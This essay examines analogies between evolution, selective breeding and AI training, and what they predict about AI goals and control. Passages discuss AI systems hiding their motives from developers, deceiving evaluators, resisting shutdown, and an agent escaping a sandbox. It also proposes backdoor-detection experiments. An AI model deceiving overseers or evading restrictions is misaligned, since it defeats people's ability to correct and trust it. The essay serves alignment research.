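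The two accounts can be reconciled. *A lens on the sharp left turn* suggests that the danger depends on how much learning happens without supervision, whether or not it involves generations that die and lose their knowledge. If so, Pope could be right about the human leap, and an AI that learns by itself for a long time could still drift from what its developers intended.

### Did evolution train minds or only set them up?

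Children are not born wanting ice cream, but learn to want it by trying some and enjoying it. Natural selection shaped the child's tongue and the brain's reward system, but the desire came from learning. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (Byrnes, 2021) therefore proposed a different comparison, in which the genome corresponds to the code that engineers write and a person's life corresponds to the training run.

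| In AI development | If evolution is the training | If a lifetime is the training |
|---|---|---|
| Training signal | Reproductive success | Pleasure, pain and other innate rewards |
| Training run | The evolution of our species | One person's life |
| Trained model | Human beings | One adult |

The comparison with lifetime learning is closer because natural selection could influence a person's values only through the genome. Pope and Alex Turner, another AI researcher, have argued for similar reasons that evidence about AI goals should come mainly from how people acquire values.

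Pope also concludes that the difference between an ancient forager and a modern office worker doesn't show what happens when a trained mind leaves the conditions that trained it, because the two are products of separate training runs in different surroundings. This argument works well for ice cream, which modern children encounter while their tastes are still forming, but less well for contraception. When the contraceptive pill went on sale in the United States in 1960, women who had grown up without it started taking it. Desires that had formed in one set of conditions led to different results in another, within a single lifetime.

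The lifetime comparison also leaves a gap between training signal and goal. Pope thinks most people would refuse to press a button that gave them overwhelming pleasure for the rest of their life but killed a member of their family. He counts this as a failure of the brain's reward system to make people want reward. But the values people acquire are related in understandable ways to what they found rewarding. For example, someone who grew up loving dogs would be unlikely to wipe dogs out after becoming very powerful.

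Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led to it, which need not include any thought about reward. So critics of the evolution argument largely agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that a trained system won't automatically want its own training signal. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue about AI, a pessimist uses human evolution to refute the idea that training on a reward produces a mind that pursues that reward, and is baffled when an optimist agrees that the idea is wrong. The optimist claims that developers can learn which training produces which goals, and choose accordingly.

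The optimist in the dialogue thinks that aliens watching early humans could have predicted that the humans' descendants would care about sex, sugar and fun, and not about gene frequency. Byrnes is less confident, and makes his case with a story about a designer called Ev, who wants humans to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful ability to learn, along with sensible drives such as an aversion to injury and an urge to explore. She tests the design on the savannah and then leaves it running for 100,000 years. When she returns, people are satisfying their urge to explore with video games indoors and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them.

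The story removes the feature of evolution that critics find most misleading, since Ev is an intelligent designer who chose every drive on purpose. It also shows how both predictions could be right. Ev could have foreseen that people would go on liking sweet food without foreseeing artificial sweeteners, and whether an AI is safe may depend on details that specific. The comparison's weak point is that Ev is absent, whereas developers who kept watching could respond when something like the first video game appeared.

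### What evolution could not do

Pope and Turner also argue that evolution had almost no chance of making humans want genetic fitness. Selection can only favour variants that exist, and no early human could have wanted inclusive genetic fitness because none had the concept. Hubinger and colleagues had already identified part of the problem in 2019, noting that nothing early humans saw or heard would have told them about genes, so DNA would have had to supply the whole concept.

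Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has usually been trained on an enormous amount of text about honesty, kindness and what people want from one another. This reverses the order in the squirrel example. Yudkowsky and Soares explain our crude tastes by saying that our ancestors needed motives before they could understand food. A modern model understands first, so training could attach a motive to a concept such as helping the user.

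That removes one obstacle, but understanding a goal doesn't make anyone adopt it. People have understood genetic fitness for decades and still don't make it their goal. In *Humans aren’t fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares asks whether readers would give up their enjoyment of beautiful sights to have more descendants. A model that has learned what helping means has also learned what pleases a grader. Having the right concept, which our ancestors lacked, makes success possible, but training still has to favour that concept over similar ones.

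Developers can also change the training when something goes wrong. In *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope argues that selection couldn't penalise a desire for ice cream on the savannah because ice cream didn't exist there, whereas developers can penalise a model for behaviour they don't want. They can also give it far more guidance than the genome gives humans. *The Standard Analogy* contrasts natural selection, whose only feedback is which genes become common, with training on billions of examples of the desired output. A commenter on Byrnes's review adds that some developers now train models on written specifications of how to behave, while humans got only crude and inconsistent drives.

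Byrnes answers that more guidance helps only if the resulting motives survive large changes in the system's ideas and options. He thinks that observing systems before such a change can't show whether their motives will survive it. Observation can still provide some evidence, because a system that kept its motives through ten moderate changes would give us more confidence about the eleventh than one that lost them at the second. But developers can correct only the faults they notice, and their ability to adjust the training method won't help much if the first serious fault appears in a system that can resist correction.

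A different objection, from the 2026 post *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, is that the argument treats evolution as having goals when it has none. In that case, human evolution isn't an example of a misspecified target, because there was no designer whose wishes the selection criterion failed to capture. The post accepts, however, that we can restate the argument by treating fitness as a loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. Gradient descent has no goals either, but we can still compare what either process rewarded with what its products want.

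In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), Kaj Sotala questions whether evolution optimised humans for fitness. The Price equation uses fitness only to weight the parents when calculating how a trait changes. Selection may favour thick fur in a cold valley and thin fur in a hot one, but it does not favour a separate trait called fitness in either place. We could therefore say that selection trained our ancestors to find food, attract mates, make allies and avoid disease. Humans still want to do all of these things, so training looks much more successful than the original argument suggests.

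Sotala also regards contraception as a misleading example. People have always had ways of limiting their families, including infanticide and neglect, and family size has long followed the economic value of children. This weakens the claim of a sudden break between human desires and reproduction. But a reply to Sotala still defends natural selection as a reasonable analogy, without relying on the idea that fitness is selection's objective. Sotala's correction applies equally to rewards in AI training, which change how a model tends to behave. We still need to know how those tendencies will carry over to new situations.

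### Are humans a reproductive success?

Jacob Cannell, another critic, thinks the argument gets the outcome of human evolution backwards. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he estimates that humans are more than 10,000 times as numerous as we would expect of a typical great ape. He argues that if intelligence tended to pull animals away from reproduction, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier intelligent species that lost interest in having young, but there are none. Cannell concedes that we could only find ourselves in a world where our own ancestors kept reproducing, which limits what we can infer from our survival.

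Some commenters on his post reply that natural selection doesn't maximise a species' numbers. Suppose a gene gives its carriers 10% more offspring than their neighbours, but each copy also slightly reduces the number of offspring everyone has. The gene's share of the population will keep growing until everyone carries it, even if the population has halved by then.

Cannell answers that the choice of measure doesn't matter for his purpose, because humans aren't close to failure on any reasonable measure. That is fair if the question is whether intelligence led to extinction. But the population grew largely because farming and medicine allowed more people to survive, which could happen even if people's desires were only loosely connected to fitness.

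Recent birth rates fit the view that they are. In *A lot of people want kids*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares note that births per woman fell in every region of the world between 1950 and 2023, and in the most industrialised regions from roughly three or four to two or fewer. About 70% of people now live in countries where fertility is too low to replace the population, according to *8 billion will die* (2025). If women have 1.5 children on average where 2.1 would keep numbers steady, each generation is about 71% as large as the one before, and after four generations the population would fall to about 26% of its original size. Even with low fertility, a country with many young people can keep growing for decades.

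Comparing births per woman exaggerates the change in reproductive success, however. Human populations hardly grew for most of prehistory, so on average only about two of each woman's children can have lived to become parents, no matter how many she bore. A couple today whose two children both survive does about as well, though far less well than modern food and medicine would allow.

People's failure to take opportunities to have more children is therefore better evidence than falling birth rates. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that sperm banks pay their donors. If men wanted above all to spread their genes, they would pay the sperm banks. Most tyrants didn't try to have thousands of children either. Many people do want children, as the supplement accepts, but hardly anyone tries to have as many descendants as possible.

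Selection still acts on humans. Groups that have more children make up a growing share of the population, and if the difference is partly genetic, later generations may want children more. Other commenters on Cannell's post reply that this takes many generations, while technology and culture change within one. An AI developer can retrain a model in weeks, so this kind of correction could be much faster for AI, if people still control the training.

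Yudkowsky and Soares expect human desires to move further from fitness as technology improves. They imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with different molecular machinery and protects the child from every disease. They think many parents would be delighted, which suggests that people care about children, not genes. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that natural selection works on inherited traits, whatever molecule carries them. If the new machinery passed the parents' traits on to grandchildren, it would continue the lineage in the sense relevant to natural selection. The example is more convincing if the treated children can't pass those traits on and their parents don't mind.

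Even if we accept that humanity is a success, it matters how the comparison carries over to AI. A commenter on *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a dialogue with Cannell, asks him to imagine a single superintelligent AI that cares about human welfare as much as a randomly chosen person cares about maximising their number of direct descendants. Cannell says he wouldn't count this as a success on average. He compares it to one medieval person suddenly taking over the world by magic, and estimates a 50% to 90% chance that the result would still do reasonably well by genetic fitness, which leaves a 10% to 50% chance of failure.

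He expects many AI systems with different goals instead. If each cares slightly about humanity and their other aims conflict, those aims should tend to cancel out, leaving the concern they share. This requires their faults to be largely independent. A million copies of one model would all have the same faults, and several models trained on similar data might too.

### How much can one case show?

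The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* defends the comparison with evolution by arguing that evolution is our only example of an outer optimisation process producing a general intelligence. A single example is worth studying closely, but it is weak grounds for a general law. Squirrels and other animals also follow instincts instead of pursuing fitness. Yudkowsky and Soares mention beavers, which try to plug a leak when they hear running water but ignore a visible leak that makes no sound. But natural selection produced all these animals, and none of them could have understood fitness. They show that natural selection tends to produce such instincts, not that every training method does.

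One case should change our minds less if it would probably have turned out the same way regardless. Suppose we are evenly split between a pessimistic view, on which training produces unintended goals nine times in ten, and an optimistic view, on which it does so one time in ten. A single relevant failure should raise our confidence in the pessimistic view from 50% to 90%. But if evolution was bound to fail because no early human could represent fitness, the failure was certain on either view and our confidence should stay at 50%. If we are 80% sure that evolution was bound to fail, our confidence should rise to only about 54%.

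Quintin Pope compares evolution to a car company run by insane clowns who use landmines as hubcaps. Its cars explode, but other carmakers learn nothing from the explosions because they would never fit landmines. He once gave human evolution about 4% of the total weight of evidence about AI goals, and gave about 60% to how individual people learn. He later shifted much of that weight to results from machine learning. In a comment on *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence*, he also rejects attempts to keep using evolution as a guide to other aspects of AI development once the argument about sudden leaps has failed.

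His position seems too strong for the claim about goals. Some causes of the gap in humans don't apply to AI, such as the lack of a concept of fitness and of anyone to make corrections. But different motives can earn the same score, and that cause does apply to AI. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this wider point when they write that any way of growing a superintelligence, including ways with no parallel in biology, is likely to run into complications. A reader replying to *The Evolution Argument Sucks* similarly says that evolution is only an example of the underlying argument, which doesn't depend on it.

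With Sotala's correction, the premise about selection holds, because differences in reproductive success determined which inherited traits spread. The premise that humans want other things also holds, and the best support for it is that people leave opportunities to reproduce unused. The premise about AI training is true of rewards but incomplete, because pretraining supplies concepts, developers choose the examples, and the network's structure makes some solutions easier to reach than others. *The Standard Analogy* cites neural networks' tendency to settle on simple solutions, which might favour the intended motive or an unwanted one, depending on which is simpler for the network.

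Human evolution therefore can't prove that training is unable to set an AI's goals. It does show that a process can select very strongly on one criterion and still produce intelligent creatures that want something else, so rewarding good behaviour doesn't guarantee good motives. It is weak evidence, though, about how often this will happen in AI. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* accepts much of the criticism of the book's argument but keeps a biological comparison, replacing natural selection with a breeder's choices.

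## Is selective breeding a better comparison?

Dog breeders decide which dogs reproduce, so a breed's temperament depends largely on what its breeders want. AI developers likewise decide which models to train further, copy and release. But a company that loses customers whenever it picks the safer of two models has less freedom than a hobby breeder. People who compare AI development to breeding disagree with those who compare it to natural selection mainly about how much this commercial pressure matters.

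### Competition as the selector

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition between companies and between armies will do most of the selecting. AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, but so do web browsers. Google's Chrome spread by taking users from Internet Explorer, and rival browsers now imitate it.

People don't generally fear browsers, so Hendrycks also has to show that the AI systems that spread will have dangerous traits. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has every option the first has and more, so it will do better whenever breaking the law is an advantage. Or suppose a firm uses two systems, one that is easy to switch off and one that its daily operations have come to depend on. When the firm wants to drop a system, it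 is more likely to drop the first, so the second tends to survive even if it does nothing to avoid being switched off.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, with or without intent. An AI that does a job so well that a person loses theirs can count. Hendrycks accepts in an appendix that selfishness in this sense need not involve seeking power or even self-preservation. A comment on *AI and Evolution*, a forum post introducing the paper, notes that caring for a child spreads the parent's genes, but the parent may still be acting out of real concern for the child. An AI could similarly spread because it helps people. We need to know what people reward to predict whether selection will favour power-seeking.

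Hendrycks also anticipates the comparison with breeding. He argues that developers may nominally choose which AI systems to keep, but they mostly choose whatever keeps them competitive. If one company breeds out a selfish trait and its product becomes less effective, another company can sell a product that still has the trait. He concludes that the distinction between artificial and natural selection isn't useful here, and that "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection".

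### How Darwinian is AI development?

Boudry and Friederich think the distinction is essential for predicting what AI systems will be like. They use a framework from Peter Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, which treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. Each evolving population has a position in an abstract "Darwinian space", whose dimensions include:

- how faithfully offspring copy their parents
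- how far success depends on an individual's own features, as opposed to luck or location
- how smooth the fitness landscape is, meaning whether small changes usually have small effects on success
- how far reproduction is the job of specialised parts, as it is in animals with eggs and sperm.

A population of wild rabbits is close to the Darwinian extreme on all of these. Most computer viruses are far from it because they copy themselves without mutating. Human empires are marginal cases because they grow at different rates but have no clear moment of reproduction.

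AI development is also some way from the Darwinian extreme, since developers make large changes as well as small ones and borrow from several lineages at once. For Boudry and Friederich, however, the most important difference is that intelligent people direct the process, and their argument depends almost entirely on it. Borrowing between companies also makes AI development less Darwinian, but it could spread a dangerous feature as easily as a safe one.

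Many dog breeds are meek and obedient because people have killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. Those dogs met Lewontin's conditions throughout, yet selection favoured traits that Hendrycks would expect it to remove. People have also bred dogs to fight, so the result depends on what the breeders want. Boudry and Friederich expect AI developers to select against signs of selfishness or deceit, which would put systems with those traits at a disadvantage.

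Competition could still push developers away from what they prefer, so Boudry and Friederich look at two other risky industries. Flying has become much safer even though airlines compete fiercely, because passengers care about crashes, regulators enforce standards and accidents are expensive. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie, Scotland, exposed serious security failures, and the resulting settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer, despite early predictions that competition to build cheap reactors would erode standards.

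These cases refute the claim that competition always makes a technology more dangerous. They are less reassuring about AI because airline passengers have an unusually strong reason to care about crashes, whereas someone whose chatbot flatters them may enjoy it and keep paying. Regulators can also concentrate on a few known ways for a reactor to fail, such as losing its coolant, while a general-purpose AI can fail in many more. Boudry and Friederich accept that this makes AI harder to regulate, but don't see why it would favour selfishness.

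Boudry and Friederich consider a harder objection, that an AI might work out what its developers are selecting for and hide its real motives. They reply that an AI would do this only if it were already selfish, so the objection assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. Their reply answers the claim that selection creates selfishness from nothing. It doesn't help much if training produces an unwanted motive in some other way, because selection on behaviour could then preserve both the motive and the ability to hide it. They allow for such scenarios but set them aside as not Darwinian.

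### Training as a kind of breeding

The comparison also applies within a single training run, where no market is involved. A shepherd breeding sheepdogs decides what a dog must do before it can have puppies, such as moving sheep without biting them, and tests the dog on real sheep. AI developers likewise choose the tasks, the training text and the grader.

Comparing AI training to selective breeding changes what counts as a failure. The argument from human evolution treats it as a failure that people don't try to have as many descendants as possible. But a shepherd judges a sheepdog by whether it herds well and is still gentle with a child it has never met, not by whether it tries to have many descendants. Similarly, we should compare a model's behaviour, in training and in new situations, with what its developers wanted.

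Breeders, like AI developers, choose which traits to favor, and the comparison with a human lifetime misses this. Parents can punish a child who enjoys bullying, but they can't change what the child's brain finds rewarding. In other ways, gradient descent gives developers more power than breeders have. It computes useful changes, while breeders must wait for them to appear. It also works on models that have already learned what people mean by honesty or helpfulness, which are more specific than anything in a dog's genome.

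Breeders, however, have the advantage of time. People have lived with dogs for thousands of years and have seen how they behave around babies, strangers and livestock, whereas developers release a new model after a few months of testing.

### What happened when Belyaev bred foxes for tameness

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began an experiment in which he selected silver foxes, a dark variety of the red fox farmed for fur, only for tameness. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* reports that the experiment began with 30 males and 100 females, and that only foxes that were friendly towards a human experimenter, for example by whining and wagging their tails, could breed. About 5% of males and 20% of females were bred in each generation.

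This is very strong selection. If tameness followed a bell curve, the tamest 5% of males would average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean and the tamest 20% of females 1.40, so the parents would average 1.73. With a heritability of 0.3, the next generation would be about 0.52 standard deviations tamer. If this rate continued for ten generations, the average fox would be tamer than all but about one in ten million of the original population.

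Most of the founding foxes were fearful of people, aggressive towards them, or both, according to *Human Social Evolution*. Several generations later, the selected foxes sought out human contact. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* infers from the speed of the change that selection acted on genetic variation already present in the founders. Belyaev didn't have to wait for new mutations, because sexual reproduction kept combining variants scattered among different foxes. He controlled which foxes bred, but not which variants arose, and he didn't need to know anything about the genes involved.

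The foxes also seemed to change in ways nobody had selected for. Researchers reported floppy ears, curly tails, shorter snouts, patches of different coat colour and breeding outside the usual season. Similar traits occur in other domestic animals, and biologists call them the "domestication syndrome".

The mathematics of breeding allows for such side effects. Take two traits, measured so that each has a genetic variance of 1, and let $r$ be the genetic correlation between them. This correlation arises when the same genes affect both traits or when the genes involved tend to be inherited together. If $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the strengths of selection on the two traits, their averages change by

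$$\Delta_1 = b_1 + r\,b_2, \qquad \Delta_2 = r\,b_1 + b_2$$

This is the Lande equation for two traits. Suppose the first trait is tameness, the second is ear floppiness, and the breeder ignores ears, so $b_2 = 0$. If $r$ is 0.2, ear floppiness increases by a fifth as much as tameness. If $r$ is zero, ear floppiness doesn't change.

Researchers dispute whether the foxes show this. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traced Belyaev's foxes to fur farms in eastern Canada. Breeders there had been selecting foxes for looks and behaviour since the late nineteenth century, Gizmodo reported. Lord and colleagues argue that most of the supposed side effects already existed in farm foxes before 1959. They also think biologists have exaggerated how consistently the syndrome appears in other species. A later genetic study, described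 by the University of Illinois, confirmed that the Siberian foxes share their origins with other farmed foxes.

This history weakens the case that selecting for tameness changed other traits as a side effect, because a trait that was already present could have become more common by chance in a small breeding population. Fur farmers had also probably been selecting for tameness without meaning to, since they tended to remove very aggressive animals, so we can't infer from the experiment how quickly a truly wild fox would become tame.

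Other studies are mixed. *Facial shape differences between rats selected for tame and aggressive behaviors* describes physical differences between rats bred for opposite temperaments. One explanation is that tameness involves changes in the neural crest, a group of embryonic cells that later contribute to the face, coat pigment and the glands that produce stress hormones. But *Exploring the Domestication Syndrome Hypothesis in Dogs* found that a dog's colouring didn't predict its level of the stress hormone cortisol. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* attributes the traits shared by domesticated animals to changes in how captive animals reproduce.

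Nobody seriously disputes that selection made the foxes tamer, so the experiment is good evidence of how far breeding can change behaviour. It is weaker evidence that selecting for tameness also changes ears and coats. *Being a Dog* reports that the tame foxes had lower cortisol. The evidence for this is stronger, but lower cortisol may not be a side effect, since a less active stress response could be part of what makes a fox tame.

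The experiment also leaves open what would have happened if the foxes had been getting cleverer at the same time.

### Does breeding for intelligence weaken control?

That possibility is central to an exchange in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued that animal breeding gives false reassurance about AI, because wool doesn't help a sheep escape its breeder but intelligence might help an AI. They write, in a passage Boudry quotes, that selecting for intelligence means "closing the very gap that enables human control". The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, adds that this selection will also make AI more likely to deceive people.

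The two-trait equations help here too. Let the first trait be capability and the second controllability. If $r$ is −0.5 and developers select only for capability, each unit of progress costs half a unit of controllability. They can prevent the loss by also selecting for controllability, with $b_2 = 0.5\,b_1$. Capability then rises by

$$\Delta_1 = b_1(1 - r^2) = 0.75\,b_1$$

so keeping control costs a quarter of the progress. With a correlation of −0.9 it would cost 81%. Neural networks don't have genetic correlations, and real developers can't add a second criterion without some loss on the first. But the example shows that a conflict between capability and control need not make control impossible. It makes control expensive, and this is where Hendrycks's argument has most force, because a developer that doesn't pay the cost will pull ahead of one that does.

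In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry doubts there is any such conflict. People have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades. The programs now easily beat every grandmaster, but they have become no harder to control. In his view, a desire to dominate has to come from programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection, and doesn't appear automatically as intelligence grows.

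Chess programs do show that $r$ can be zero. They also became less transparent without resisting their owners, whereas Hendrycks tends to combine lack of transparency with resistance. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, used rules that people could inspect, while AlphaZero later taught itself to play in a way that is much harder to understand. But a chess program can only choose moves. However strong it becomes, it can't copy itself or mislead the people testing it, so we can't infer from chess what happens in systems that write code and use computers. A reader commenting on Boudry's later essay points to an incident in which an AI agent running on OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox, a closed test environment, and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

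### One breeder or many?

Müller and colleagues also object that nobody is in overall charge of AI breeding, so they think it resembles ecology more than farming. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. Even if the original developer selects for docility, a social media platform may later select for whatever holds people's attention, and a criminal may select for the ability to get past security filters.

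Boudry answers that domestication has nearly always worked this way. Thousands of medieval farmers and dog owners made their own choices without central coordination, often without thinking about the long-term effects. Because they wanted different things, they produced many breeds. He expects variety among AI breeders to make it less likely that all systems will converge on the same selfish type. He compares platforms and criminals to tobacco companies, which designed cigarettes to be addictive. The harm is real, but it comes from people's intentions and not from blind evolution.

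He is right that having many breeders is not the same as having none. But variety protects us only if the danger comes from the typical system. If each of 1,000 independent groups has a one in 1,000 chance of breeding a dangerous system, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. Breeders with different aims may also share some requirements. Unlike farmers, who didn't all want clever sheep, nearly all AI developers want capable systems.

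The tobacco comparison is also less comforting than Boudry intends. He is right about who is to blame, but smokers still ended up with a product that was hard to give up because companies selected for sales. Müller and colleagues similarly ask who was controlling whom as people bred stronger cannabis. Boudry thinks this question adds nothing, since we can explain the result by what growers and users wanted. Either way, people can use selection to produce something they find hard to control.

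### Can breeders spot rare failures?

Boudry condensed his case into a letter to *PNAS*, and Müller and colleagues replied on 2 July 2026. They objected, among other things, that people may miss rare failures if they can judge complex AI systems only by how the systems behave. They call such testing "phenotypic", because an organism's phenotype is its observable traits, including behaviour, as opposed to its genes.

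Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that breeders have always worked like this. For thousands of years they chose dogs by appearance and behaviour, without knowing what a gene was. He accepts that breeding this way carries some risk, and his paper with Friederich mentions breeders who accidentally produced poisonous potatoes by reactivating a dormant gene.

If a model passes all of 10,000 independent tests, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about one in 3,300. At that rate, a model that people use a million times a day could still fail about 300 times a day. Passing more tests would lower the limit, but only for situations like the ones in the tests.

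Dog breeders faced the same problem with much less at stake. A dog that bites without warning hurts whoever is nearby, and its owner can stop it from breeding again. But every copy of a model has the same weights, so an input that makes one copy fail will probably make the others fail too. A dog also can't recognise a temperament test and behave well until the test is over.

Müller and colleagues worry most about this last possibility. They say that AI systems already deceive people and that this could give them leverage over humans. Boudry thinks current models only appear to deceive. Biologists use the word for false signals that benefit the deceiver, and he argues that a language model gains nothing by misleading anyone, because its future spread doesn't depend on doing so. When models behave deceptively, developers usually retrain them, which is how domestication is supposed to work.

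I don't think a model has to gain anything for this to be a problem. If a grader mistakenly rewards misleading answers, training will make them more common. Retraining selects against the deception that developers notice, but it may also favour the deception they miss, just as a breeder who kills the dogs that growl could end up with dogs that bite without growling.

The July reply also appeals to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that caution can also do harm. He blames the principle for opposition to nuclear power, which prolonged the use of deadlier fossil fuels, and for delays to a genetically modified rice that could have prevented blindness. But he accepts that a rule against truly catastrophic risks might be reasonable, and he supports a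 ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. The two sides therefore disagree less about policy than about how near the danger is.

### What evidence would separate the two sides?

Comparing the behavior of new and old models isn't enough to show whether capability and controllability conflict. Boudry cites the commentator Will Rinehart, who argues that models have scored better on alignment tests over time, partly because competition rewards companies for improving them. This is evidence against a steady decline in safety. But we would see the same trend if capability and controllability were unrelated, or if they conflicted and developers worked hard enough to compensate. These two explanations have different implications for a company that cuts its spending on safety.

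To tell them apart, researchers could train a series of increasingly capable models while keeping the effort spent on controllability fixed, then measure how often each model evades restrictions or resists correction when it is able to. If the more capable models did so no more often, Boudry's chess example would apply more widely than it now seems to. If the rate rose steadily with capability, the objection about breeding for intelligence would be right, and the size of the increase would indicate how much extra effort control requires. The result might well differ between abilities. For example, getting better at computer security may make a model harder to control even if getting better at chemistry does not.

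The dispute about rare failures needs a different experiment. One team could secretly train faults into some models, such as a phrase that triggers harmful behaviour, and another team could try to identify the faulty models from their behaviour alone. Müller and colleagues would expect the second team to miss more faults as the models became more complex. If the second team kept finding the faults even in more complex models, judging AI by its phenotype would look about as safe as judging dogs that way.

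Boudry says that for deception to count as Darwinian, deceptive systems would have to out-compete honest ones over many generations, with each generation inheriting the trait from the last. Companies already have some of the data needed to test this. They could check whether models that mislead or flatter users keep more customers, and whether the models they build next do it more. If both are true, that would support Hendrycks, even though people chose which models to keep.

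In their own letter to *PNAS*, Rana and Singh say they want regulators to make this kind of assessment routine, and propose adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing AI checks. It would examine the whole system around a model as well as the model's abilities.

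## Does guiding variation give control over the result?

A dog breeder chooses among the puppies in each litter. Someone developing an AI system that rewrites its own code can also choose which versions to keep, but the system, rather than a person, guides the variation by making each version a deliberate attempt at improvement.

In *Artificial Life*, Farmer and Belin (1991) thought people would begin by modifying the "genomes" of artificial organisms for commercial purposes, much as car makers revise their blueprints, and that the organisms could later control their own genomes. They imagined a giraffe that realises its offspring would do well with longer necks and engineers their genes to match. They expected this kind of evolution to be extremely fast, because each generation could pass on what it had learned and because design is more efficient than random guessing.

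A better-guided search reaches a high score sooner, but whether people get what they wanted depends on what the score measures.

### A coding agent that rewrites itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine shows how such a system can work. It is named partly after the Gödel machine, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Nobody can produce such proofs for most practical changes, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, used tests instead.

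The experiment started with a single coding agent, made up of a language model and a short program that let the model run commands and edit files. The program could change, but the model stayed fixed. In each round, the system picked a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent read the records of its own attempts at some programming tasks, suggested a new feature and added it to its own code. The system then tested the new agent and stored it in the archive if it ran and could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

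After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the test tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in open-source software, compared with 20% for the starting agent. A separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improved agents could, for example, replace a few lines instead of overwriting a whole file, or make several attempts at a task and have a language model pick the best. These features also worked with other models. When Zhang and colleagues switched to a newer one, the starting agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent 59.5%. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a later system that solved 78.3% of a 60-task sample from SWE-bench, though with a different language model.

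Both self-modification and the archive contributed to the gains. Progress soon tapered off when the starting agent did all the rewriting. When the system kept only the latest working version, one bad change made later improvements harder. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents.

People still chose the tasks, the scoring and the rule for picking parents, and the agents couldn't change any of these. According to *Hyperagents* (2026), people had also handcrafted the step that produced instructions for the next change. The paper describes a successor that can modify this step too, which moves more of the guidance from people to the system.

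### When programs design their successors

To model AI programs that design their successors, Harris pictures all possible programs on an endlessly branching tree. Branches lead from each program to the successors it might design, and each branch has a fixed probability. Evolution only moves outwards, because a redesigned program is very unlikely to turn back into one of its ancestors. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power that people allocate to its descendants. People can therefore set any program's fitness, but they can't add branches to the tree.

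Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model. Suppose every program designs only one successor, which is slightly worse than itself. People can give the successor less computing power, but there is no better program to give that power to, so fitness can fall to zero. Harris finds this counterintuitive, since an intelligent system seems to have little reason to design a worse successor. But a temporary drop in fitness can lead to later gains, as it did in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

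A program's own fitness is therefore a poor guide to its long-run success. Harris uses the lineage exponent instead, which is the average factor by which a program's line of descendants grows per generation:

$$g = \lim_{s \to \infty} Z(s)^{1/s}$$

Here $Z(s)$ is the size of the line after $s$ generations, starting from one copy. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, A has three offspring and B has one. After three generations, A's line still has three members and B's has four. After ten, B's line has 512. The lineage exponent is 1 for A and 2 for B, and B's line takes over even though A itself was three times as fit as B.

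Biologists call a similar effect "survival of the flattest". If a small mutation can ruin a very fit organism, most of its offspring will be much less fit. A less fit organism that tolerates mutation can leave more descendants in the long run, and experiments with viruses have confirmed this.

People who fund whichever program performs best today may therefore back a line with poor prospects. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a 2025 system whose developers found a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for further improvement. They rated each agent by the combined results of its descendants. This rating is a better guide, but developers can only calculate it once the agent has some descendants.

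Harris proves that average fitness approaches its maximum under two conditions. The fitness that programs can reach must have a finite limit, and every program must have at least some minimum chance, $\eta$, of producing a "locked" copy of itself. A locked copy is as fit as the original and can only make exact copies of itself. Locked copies preserve the best fitness so far, however badly later designs turn out, and they outgrow less fit programs. If two locked lines start at the same size, one with a fitness of 1.9 and the other 1.8, the fitter line will be more than 200 times as large as the other after 100 generations.

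Average fitness can rise and fall forever if the only guarantee is that each program has some chance of designing a successor at least as fit as itself. Without the finite limit on fitness, a new program can be so fit that its offspring swamp all the existing locked copies, even if most of those offspring are useless.

Developers could approximate locking by keeping old versions running unchanged. But this would preserve whatever scored best, whether or not people wanted it. Even if nearly every program ends up close to the maximum fitness, a few bad ones may remain or keep appearing. If a single bad program could cause a catastrophe, this convergence wouldn't make the population safe.

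### When deception pays

Suppose an AI can gain computing power both by being capable and by misleading its evaluators. Harris adds the two contributions and assumes that capability and deception evolve independently. Under the same two conditions, the population approaches maximum capability and maximum deception.

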